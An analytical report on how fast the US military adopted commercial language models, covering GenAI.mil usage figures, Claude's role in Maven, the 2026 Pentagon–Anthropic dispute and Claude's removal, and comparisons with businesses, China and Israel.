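Both ends of the range are unlikely. The fastest documented arrival of a public model on a classified network took 35 days, so even at that speed, a 40-day lag would have left the raid's planners five days to start using Opus 4.5. At the other end, Palantir had little reason to keep Claude 3 once it could offer a better model. If the military used the Claude Gov models announced in June 2025, and Anthropic had built those on Claude 4, the lag was 226 days for the raid and 282 for the war. This estimate is a guess, but probably closer to the truth than either end of the range.

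Even the longest lag is a few days short of two years. The raid came 422 days after defense staff first got Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and the war came after 478 days. Regular use in operations within a year of access would have been clear evidence against the strong version of the slow-integration claim, but the documented uses came two to four months after that year ended. Regular use may have begun earlier, because Anthropic was already describing Claude as part of "mission workflows" in July 2025, eight months after access began.

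### What Claude inherited from Maven

These lags look short partly because Claude was added to a program that had been running for more than seven years. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Manson told Hendrix that when the team sent its first algorithms to American forces in Somalia, their labels flickered on and off and marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Old computer systems and security checks slowed installation. Even after the software spotted a man hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, she said, it remained "extremely shonky for years".

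When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms did not work well on snow or tanks, so the Americans collected new imagery and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By 2024, CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 sources of data. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

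That result came before Claude reached Palantir's classified platform, so most of the saving in staff can't be due to Claude. When Claude arrived, Maven already had the data connections, the accredited network, the on-screen map and officers who knew how to use it, so Palantir's engineers only had to connect one more component. The 478 days between Claude's arrival and the Iran war fairly measure how fast an established program can put a new model to work. Maven's own history is the better guide for a use built from nothing, and it took almost nine years from its launch to the Iran war.

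Maven's team also found it hard to repeat its success in new places. It retrained its algorithms to recognize Chinese warships and tried to put the software on drones. In video demonstrations the algorithms could pick out a destroyer, but sea spray on the lens sometimes made them lose track of a ship. They arrived late, and drone makers preferred their own software. A newer project, a $100 million prize contest for drone swarms that obey spoken orders, would use language models for a job no existing system does. It was still at the research stage in spring 2026.

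One possible exception comes from the Iran war. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that nine crew members had used AI "bots" to convert data to the secret level and show it in aircraft cockpits within two to three seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*. He credited the tool with saving many aircraft over 60 days. No one has named the model that runs the bots, so the case can't go into the record yet. If it is a frontier model, this would be the best evidence that a small group can quickly build a new combat use without a program like Maven.

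## How many defense staff use the models, and for what?

By late September 2026, about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil at least once, and about half a million used it nearly every day. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, gave both figures at a conference (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Most of the documented use is for paperwork. Officials say the models save a lot of time, but apparently nobody has published a comparison of staff who use them with similar staff who don't.

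### Who counts as a user

Most official figures are counts of "unique users", meaning anyone who has used the portal at least once. The total can only rise, and a planner who works in the portal all day counts the same as a sergeant who opened it once.

Some people logged in because their leaders told them to. Hegseth's launch message said he expected every member of the department "to log in, learn it" and start using it immediately, according to Joint Base San Antonio. A Navy spokesperson described GenAI.mil as the service's "mandated platform" in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, however, told Nextgov that the growth had been "organic". In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said staff were also under pressure because staff cuts and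 the war with Iran had left fewer people with more work. He doesn't expect everyone to use the portal, since many staff are mechanics.

Officials often contrast the current totals with 80,000 earlier users, but this compares a few older tools with a new portal, so it does not show how fast GenAI.mil itself grew. Emil Michael said in June that there had been 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier, when staff relied on "homebrew" models. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the 80,000 as GenAI.mil's first users and attributes the later growth to the arrival of Gemini. But the portal opened with Gemini, and a Google executive told Nextgov that it had 500,000 users within a week.

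Michael's figure of 1.5 million has caused more confusion. He said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", which DefenseScoop reported as users and The Next Web as daily users. They were almost certainly people who had used it at least once. His figure falls between Hegseth's count that same month of more than 1.3 million unique users and the CDAO's statement on 23 June that over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal. Three months later, Mazol's estimate of near-daily users was a third of Michael's figure.

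The September figures conflict too. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that count to the Pentagon's top AI officer in the same week that Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. A weekly count can't exceed the total to date. Mazol's number was probably out of date, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total in early July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Or the weekly figure may add up the users of each product, counting someone twice if they opened both Gemini and ChatGPT. If it means 2 million separate people, two-thirds of the workforce used the portal in a single week, which would be the best evidence of wide use so far.

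| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 500,000 | Users in the first week, according to Google | Nextgov |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | 1.3 million | People "actively" using it | Nextgov |
| June | More than 1.3 million | Unique users | AFCEA |
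| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day", probably all users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million | People who "have used" it | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, probably to date | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

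### Two or three prompts a week

Prompts, the questions and instructions people type in, are a better guide to how much they use the portal. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) took its figures from a Pentagon LinkedIn post, which counted 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts:

57,000,000 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 44 prompts per user

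The article appeared on 22 May, 164 days after the portal opened, so the average user had entered about two prompts a week.

The LinkedIn figures may be older than the article. They include 870,000 sessions with AI agents, but an official had already counted more than 1.1 million by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). At the official's rate of 180,000 sessions a week, the total would have passed 870,000 in early April. If the prompt count also dates from then, the average rises to about two and a half prompts a week.

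On either date, the whole portal averaged roughly 2.4 to 3.4 million prompts a week. If 1.5 million people had each entered one prompt every working day, the weekly total would have been 7.5 million. At most about 135,000 people could have been entering five every working day.

Even Mazol's half a million near-daily users are hard to reconcile with the spring traffic. At one prompt each working day, they would enter 2.5 million prompts a week, which is most or all of that traffic. Either use grew a lot by September, or a "power user" can be someone who asks about one question a day.

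It is unclear whether use was growing by June, when Hegseth reported a total of 77 million prompts. If the LinkedIn figure was current on 22 May, staff entered the next 20 million prompts in less than six weeks, a faster rate than before. If it dated from early April, they took about eight weeks or more, a slower rate.

The number of prompts doesn't measure their value, since one user can summarize a long report with a single prompt while another might need ten to get a decent paragraph. But the average number of prompts per user limits how much time the portal could have saved. Jonathan Hudgins of Google told AFCEA that administrative tasks take two to three hours of a service member's day. Even if every prompt saved a full hour, the average user would have saved two or three hours a week.

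### Reports to Congress and other paperwork

Many of the documented tasks involve turning existing documents into new ones. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) lists meeting summaries for senior leaders, award submissions and project checklists. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates of what an operation would require and after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation. Michael also mentioned job descriptions.

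The CDAO also sends a task force to help units build AI into their work. It has visited two Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

The table shows the savings officials claim for this kind of work and what they compared them with.

| Task | Claimed result | Who made the claim | Compared with |
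|---|---|---|---|
| An annual report to Congress | 5 hours instead of 200 | Michael, in DefenseScoop | His own figure for staff time, with no report named |
| Another report to Congress | Done in about a week by a smaller team | Glassman, in DefenseScoop | The team's opinion that it was their best in five years |
| A personnel database at Navy Recruiting Command | Built in three months instead of several years | Kliger's team, in Nextgov | Presumably a guess at the time needed without AI |
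| Statements of work at a Defense Logistics Agency laboratory | Hours instead of weeks | Kliger's team, in Nextgov | Not stated |
| Workflows at Fort Bragg | Minutes instead of days | A Pentagon LinkedIn post, in Collins | Not stated |
| "Many tasks" across the department | Days instead of months | CDAO | Not stated |

These claims all come from officials who promote the portal or staff who used it, and none includes a method that outsiders could repeat. Some of the comparisons may also be unfair. Michael's five hours is the time to draft a report, while the 200 hours presumably include gathering facts and getting approval, which people still have to do.

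The department sent Congress around 1,400 reports in 2020, according to Collins. If we take Michael's claim at face value, saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 130 people. That would be useful, but it is tiny compared with a workforce of 3 million.

The Navy database may be the more promising example. Kliger's team estimates that it saves 10 weeks of labor a year, and it can keep doing so without anyone prompting the model.

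### Writing an operations order

The most detailed account of staff planning comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used language models during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three officers on its staff described the process for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They don't say whether any of their tools came from GenAI.mil.

An operations order tells a brigade's battalions what to do, where and when. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed the talk. Another tool, trained on the structure of Army orders, turned the transcript into a first draft of the order within 30 minutes.

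The brigade finished three full orders in about 23 hours each. If the draft was ready by about the thirteenth hour, officers needed about ten more hours to finish. The "30 minutes" is therefore the time for only one step of the process.

The officers believe this was much faster than most brigades manage at the training center, but they give no times for other brigades or for their own without AI. Their brigade had also spent a year building AI into its planning, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that battalions finished their defensive orders 72 hours ahead of time and that the defense held. He partly credited drones for the brigade's speed, so it is unclear how much the language models contributed.

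Checking took up some of the time the tools saved. The Modern War Institute article lists wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on a map used to coordinate movement) in the wrong order, invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to trust the drafts. In combat, any of these errors could have led a unit to fire on its own side or miss a meeting point. The tools also ran on connected, unclassified networks, which the officers warn a brigade may not have in a war.

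The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Bell's reason was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". His officers argued that commanders should make such judgments themselves, so a better model might overcome Bell's objection but not theirs.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Users' accounts are more mixed than the official ones. An official who pays for Claude privately told Vincent in September that 20 minutes at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That estimate is no better measured than Michael's figures. If the job involves CUI, the official also can't be comparing identical work, because CUI can't go into the public Claude.

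The official's reasons were that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other programs could not send requests to its models, and that it did not work inside the official's email inbox. The official also said, "I can't build agents."

That last complaint seems to conflict with the Pentagon's count of more than 100,000 agents by April and hundreds of thousands by June. Staff build them with Agent Designer, a Google tool that the portal has offered since March. A user describes a task in ordinary language and gets an assistant that others can reuse. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* calls these agents "narrow, task-specific assistants" and cites one that answers questions using the Air Force's dress and appearance rules.

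The official probably meant something more powerful, such as an agent that reads incoming email, finds the relevant files and updates a record in another system. That kind of agent would be hard to build without API access or a connection to the inbox. The official may also have been describing ChatGPT and Grok, which had joined the portal less than two weeks earlier, or may not have known about Agent Designer.

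The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much staff use them. Breaking Defense defines a session as one user running one agent once. By mid-April, 103,000 agents had logged 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 each. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most about one in seven of the portal's users could have run an agent in a given week. A few popular agents probably accounted for much of that use, and many others may have been experiments.

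Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Formal training has reached far fewer people than the portal has. DefenseScoop reported that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June and that there was a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the users Michael counted.

A shortage of computing power may also limit heavier use. Stanley told the September conference, "We don't have the capacity." He wants the department to match the size of each model to the job, according to Harper. Staff who write routine memos may therefore get smaller, cheaper models even when the newest ones are available.

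### Who has checked the savings

No inspector general report, Government Accountability Office audit or representative survey of GenAI.mil's users appears to be public. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates or any assessment of the portal's output quality. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

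He is right that the total would be hard to measure, but individual tasks are easier. A command could compare two similar teams on one kind of report, one with the model and one without, and have someone count the errors without knowing which team used it. The Navy has started an "AI Efficiency Challenge" with a four-step method for documenting gains, according to ExecutiveGov. Its results will be more useful if the Navy also records how long the same tasks took before AI and how much time staff spend correcting the model's drafts.

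## How long did it take to replace Claude?

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. President Trump and Hegseth ordered it to stop on 27 February 2026, and a Pentagon official said on 5 October, 220 days later, that it had done so. Most of the documented use was through Maven, which apparently switched to other models in less than five months.

In the absence of a direct test of how much the models help, a removal gives some indirect evidence. If staff had come to depend on Claude, taking it away should have been slow or painful. The measurement is simple:

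- Replacement time = date of last use − date of the order to remove the model

### The dispute

Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language, which conflicted with Anthropic's contract terms. The company had already loosened those terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes an appeals court's later account of the events. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

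Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic about an hour before the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Officials usually reserve it for companies from hostile countries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

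The Pentagon argued that a vendor that restricts lawful uses of a critical tool inserts itself into the chain of command and endangers troops. Amodei replied that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A contract term doesn't switch off a model in the middle of an operation, but accepting the exceptions would still have let a private company rule out two kinds of mission that the Pentagon might consider legal.

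Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth also gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. Anthropic's lawyers called this contradictory because the Pentagon was demanding Claude for its own use while forbidding contractors to use it. The grace period is evidence that the department thought it could not immediately do without Claude, and the strikes on Iran began the next day.

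Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). On 25 September, however, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing.

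Lin's ruling did not stop the removal. A week later, at a defense industry conference in September, top Pentagon official Emil Michael reaffirmed the blacklist, saying the label still applied because the appeals court had not suspended it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### From the order to the last use

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September. Some accounts give the end of August, presumably because they count six months from Hegseth's announcement.

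Three months later the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements. In a July memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report that credits Breaking Defense. If contractors still had to search their systems for Claude in July, the Pentagon probably had no complete list of where it was.

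A week before the 2 September deadline, the Russian business site BFM.ru reported in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* that the Pentagon had removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products and would finish by the end of September, so the department no longer expected to meet the deadline.

| Date | State of the removal | Days since the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Pentagon still testing replacements | 101 | Tech Times |
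| By about 10 July | Maven moved to other models, if "months ago" means at least two | At most 133 | Michael, in Vincent |
| 26 August | 90 percent removed | 180 | BFM.ru |
| 2 September | Deadline in the removal order | 187 | Bot Mutiny |
| 10 September | "About 90%" moved | 195 | Michael, in Vincent |
| Late September | Claude still in use for intelligence work | About 210 | Unnamed sources, in Genbeta |
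| 5 October | Use had stopped | 220 | A Pentagon official, in Genbeta |

The last two rows come from Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish technology site's account of a BBC report. The official said only that use had already ended, so 220 days is an upper limit and is graded C. The replacement may have met the revised target of 30 September or missed it by a few days. Either way, it ran about a month past the original deadline, and Genbeta notes that nobody has explained why. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report that also draws on the BBC, attributes the overrun to Claude's presence in several systems.

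The 90 percent figure was the same on 26 August and 10 September. Michael may have been repeating an old estimate, or the last tenth may have been the hardest to replace. It's also unclear whether the percentage is a share of systems, users or contracts. These could differ greatly, because one Maven account system serves many more people than a contractor's research tool.

Accounts conflict on when Claude left Maven. Michael said that "all" of the Maven and Palantir work had moved months before September. Genbeta reported that Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after the deadline, and its sources, mostly unnamed former defense officials and contractors, say Claude supported operations against Iran until late September. Michael had pushed for the break and wanted it to look painless, but his account of Maven seems more likely to be right. He was speaking on the record about a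 system thousands of people use, while the claim that Claude was still in Maven reached Genbeta through at least one other newsroom. Claude could have supported the same operations through other intelligence systems, which would fall within the remaining 10 percent.

Michael said Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok in place of Claude by September. The Pentagon also tested Gemini, but he did not say that Maven had it. No source says which model replaced Claude in each of the smaller systems.

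### A swap in minutes, and then the rest

In early March, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was "simple" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The magazine said a swap on a classified network would take minutes. That is believable if the replacement is already installed and approved. Software such as Maven sends a model text and gets text back, so an engineer can switch models by changing a setting.

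Getting the replacement approved can take far longer. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that software changes in the department can be "excruciating" and even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". The Pentagon had a head start in this case because OpenAI's models already had approval for secret and top-secret work in Microsoft's clouds, where Palantir was an early customer.

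The software around the model has to change too. For example, a program might ask Claude for a list of vehicles in a fixed format and put each line on a map. If the new model adds a sentence at the top, the program may fail or put a marker in the wrong place. A new model might also refuse to read a document stamped "secret", a problem Anthropic had reduced in Claude Gov.

Then someone has to check the answers. Suppose an intelligence cell has written 40 standing prompts for Claude, and its analysts decide to test each one on 50 old reports for which they know the right answer. Reading each result takes six minutes:

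40 × 50 × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

An engineer would finish the swap itself on the first morning, but one analyst would need five working weeks to run the tests and would have to retest any prompt that needed rewriting. A cell could skip the tests, and some probably did.

Staff also have to learn where the new model goes wrong. People who have used Claude for months know which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that during the changeover they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Scientific American expected power users to have the most trouble, because they had built the most customized workflows. Nobody has reported how many errors the changeover caused, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of errors in a classified targeting system.

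### Interchangeable or unimportant?

Michael treats the migration as a success for a system with several suppliers. On that view, Maven can add a new model within a few months, even from a company it has not used before, and later changes should be faster because ChatGPT and Grok are now both connected. He said each has different strengths "depending on the mission", which suggests that users can choose between them, as one would expect from a modular system. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

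Claude may have been easy to replace because it was doing little. Kahn said in March that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. Defense One's reporting that Maven could work without Claude also supports this explanation. Summarizing is among the easiest jobs to hand to another model, since readers can cope with a different style.

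A quick replacement is weaker evidence for the skeptic's view than it seems, because replacement time measures how much staff needed Claude in particular. They may still have relied heavily on having a language model. By 2026 several companies sold models that could summarize reports and turn a planner's question into a database search, so even heavy users might have switched quickly. Genbeta's sources called Claude fundamental for processing large amounts of information, which is consistent with ChatGPT taking over the same work a month later.

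Some of the 220 days were probably spent waiting, so the slow part of the migration doesn't prove that Claude was deeply integrated either. An office with a six-month deadline has little reason to finish in two, especially during a war and when its staff like the tool they have. Contractors could also reasonably have hoped that the ban would collapse before September. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), although the appeals court in Washington refused two weeks later to suspend the other designation.

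Maven's shorter time is therefore the better guide to how fast the military can replace a model when it hurries. If Maven's switch finished between early June and early July, it took roughly 100 to 130 days, including the months of trials needed to choose a supplier. GPT-5.2 took only 35 days to reach Microsoft's classified clouds, but Microsoft was just updating an existing service, and the model counted as available without anyone having to rewrite a workflow.

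The evidence best fits wide but fairly simple use. Claude was in enough places that contractors were still looking for it in July, and the Pentagon missed its deadline for removing it from the last few. But no public account describes a unit that had to change its organization, staffing or doctrine to replace Claude. A unit that had rebuilt its work around agents designed for Claude would have had much more to redo, and Kahn's description suggests that there were few such units in March, at least on classified networks.

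Records of offices' output would distinguish the two readings better than dates can. If a targeting staff produced as much in the week after the switch as in the week before, either the new model was just as good or neither model mattered much. An office that lost Claude before it had a substitute would be a more useful comparison. If its reports still came out on time, Claude had not made much difference. The Pentagon has not said whether there were any such offices.

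## Is the American delay short or long by comparison?

American waits for new models are short next to the years that many weapons have taken to reach service, but that is a lenient standard for software. Comparisons with other armed forces are mixed. Chinese military hospitals were reportedly using a new model about two months after its release, well within the American range. Israel was using commercial models heavily in a war almost two years before the first American operation known to have involved one. NATO took 15 months to bring Palantir's Maven into full service after buying it.

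### American businesses

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21 percent, according to TechInformed, which cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. By September, about 57 percent of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil at least once.

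The Pentagon's lead is smaller than it looks, because the business figure counts organizations and the Pentagon figure counts people. The Census survey counts a plumbing firm with five employees as much as a national bank. It would also count the whole department as one organization, which could have answered yes to using AI years ago because of Project Maven.

Weighting firms by their number of employees makes the comparison fairer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the same survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that those firms had 32 percent of all employees. Many of these employees may not have used AI themselves. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

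Those big office employers are probably the Pentagon's closest civilian counterparts. GenAI.mil opened in the middle of the survey period, when 40 to 50 percent of them still reported no use of AI. This gives some support to Marcuse's claim, in his CNAS essay, that the Pentagon is ahead of most large private companies in adopting AI. He works for Google, which supplies the portal, and he concedes that the department does not lead in every respect. He also says the portal's 1.7 million users are "more than 42 percent" of the defense population, which implies about 4 million people, not 3 million.

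Civilian and military use both look shallow. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, and the average GenAI.mil user entered two or three prompts a week in the spring.

Growth rates are also hard to compare. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no in October and yes in December. The share of firms planning to use AI within six months rose from about 9 percent at the start of 2025 to more than 20 percent a year later, but some of that rise presumably comes from the new wording.

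None of these percentages measures how long a bank or hospital takes to approve a new model, which is the closest civilian equivalent of the access lag. Microsoft offered GPT-5.2 in its classified clouds 35 days after releasing it to commercial customers, but a bank's lawyers and security staff may also want to review the model. If their review took five weeks, the bank's employees would have waited as long as an intelligence analyst. A fair comparison would need the dates when staff at regulated companies could first use a given model, and companies have little reason to publish those.

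### Laser-guided bombs and Maven

Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Kreps contrasts it with the early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management, which were technically workable long before the military used them widely. Long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept them in trials or minor roles for years. Project Maven, by contrast, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year.

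This comparison measures the bombs' delay until they became central to operations, but Maven's only until its first use. American forces used early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, so the bombs' delay would be shorter if measured to first use.

Maven looks much slower if we measure the time it took to reach wide use. The program began in April 2017, and its software worked badly for years. In September 2024, Palantir won a contract worth nearly $100 million to support every military service with Maven Smart System, according to DefenseScoop. By April 2025, American combatant commands around the world were using it heavily, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Maven therefore took at most eight years to reach wide use. Kreps gives no years for the bombs, so we can't tell from her essay whether Maven got there faster than they did.

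She also cites the 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Google as a way to speed up integration, but OpenAI's model took another 441 days to reach GenAI.mil.

### Why a login beats a missile

A comparison between a language model and a weapon is biased in the model's favor for three reasons.

The delays for weapons and language models are measured from different points. The 16 years that the THAAD missile defense system took include its design, failed tests and first production. A language model's delay is measured from its public release, after the equivalent work, including the research and training, is finished.

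A weapon also has to be manufactured for each unit that uses it. Once a model is running in an approved cloud, a thousand more officers can use it without anyone building more copies, although heavy use requires more chips. If a missile takes five years to develop, two to test and six to produce in sufficient numbers, the total delay is 13 years. Only the two years between a working product and the first unit allowed to use it are comparable to a model's access lag.

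A weapon usually arrives with trained crews and spare parts, whereas a staff officer can get a login for an AI model without any training. The login date therefore marks an earlier stage of adoption than a weapon's fielding date.

The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter allows a fairer comparison because it was already flying in 2013, so the six years until the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 exclude the design work. GPT-4 was approved for use in a top-secret cloud 254 days after it was installed there, so the helicopter took roughly eight or nine times as long. Some of the difference is reasonable, since an unmanned helicopter can crash into the ship it is landing on.

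Manufacturing does not explain all the older delays either. Senior officers' resistance contributed to the US Navy's 15-year delay in integrating radio, and language models could face similar resistance.

A closer precedent may be the commercial GPS receiver, which the armed forces did not have to design. Kreps recalls that soldiers adopted these receivers quickly and informally in the 1990s, before there was standard training or maintenance for them. She expects some units to adopt AI in the same way, such as by drafting intelligence summaries with unapproved language models. The access lag covers only approved use, so it may overstate how long some staff went without a model. Unapproved use also carries security risks. Ukrainian soldiers relied on Telegram for tactical messages until September 2024, when the government banned it from official devices because Russia could exploit it to track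 them.

### China: what the army asked for and what it used

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security firm Recorded Future, China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and defense industry began naming DeepSeek in procurement documents in February, 12 to 39 days after R1's release. By late May, Haver's team had counted more than 150 references, some of them to the same documents.

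These documents show demand, not use. A tender invites companies to bid, so it comes even earlier than a contract, and none of the measures used for American models counts a contract as the end of the delay. McFaul and Bresnick analyzed thousands of the documents for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and say they cannot make comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats an earlier set, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records it reviewed had been built (Taipei Times, 2025).

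A tender is weak evidence that the PLA is using a model. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province issued a tender for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes a report by two House committees that cites a notice with the same two phrases, dated July 10 and apparently from 2026. Another unit may have copied the specification, but if it was the same project, the PLA was still trying to buy the range 16 months after first asking for it. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

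The best evidence of actual use comes from hospitals. FDD (2025) cites a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 that the PLA was using DeepSeek's latest models in non-combat roles, including to suggest treatment plans in military hospitals. One of these hospitals, run by the command responsible for defending Beijing, said it had authorized an "embedded deployment", according to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*. If the model was R1, the access lag was at most 62 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro took at most 67 days to reach GenAI.mil, where the whole department could use it, while the Chinese reports describe use in a few organizations.

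DeepSeek is also easier to install. It publishes its models' weights, so a hospital can download a model and run it on its own computers without asking the company for permission or going through the kind of negotiation over terms of use that kept Claude off GenAI.mil. The hospital still needs chips and someone to approve the system. One PLA request from May 2026 called for four Chinese model families to run on an internal network with no internet access.

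Wider adoption seems to have been slow. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek tools over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. They mention some pilot projects but call adoption "nascent". Chinese military researchers also report that R1 is too large to run on small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The speed of the tenders therefore doesn't show that China's military is overtaking America's in using AI.

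### Israel: heavy use within months of the attack

Israel provides the earliest strong evidence of the use of commercial models in a war. In March 2024 its military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to internal company information that the Associated Press reviewed (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*).

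The two-hundredfold increase was published without a starting point, so it could mean growth from 50 requests a day to 10,000 or from 50,000 to 10 million. It also combines two companies' products, and the data do not identify the OpenAI models, so the time they took to reach missions is unknown.

We know more about what the tools did. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then search the text for people giving each other directions and check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. Another officer reported seeing targeting mistakes caused by bad translations of Arabic into Hebrew. Fortune reported that Microsoft later acknowledged its work for the Israeli military but said it had found no evidence that its AI or cloud had been used to target or harm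 people in Gaza. That is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts, unless Microsoft doesn't count translation that feeds a targeting system as use for targeting.

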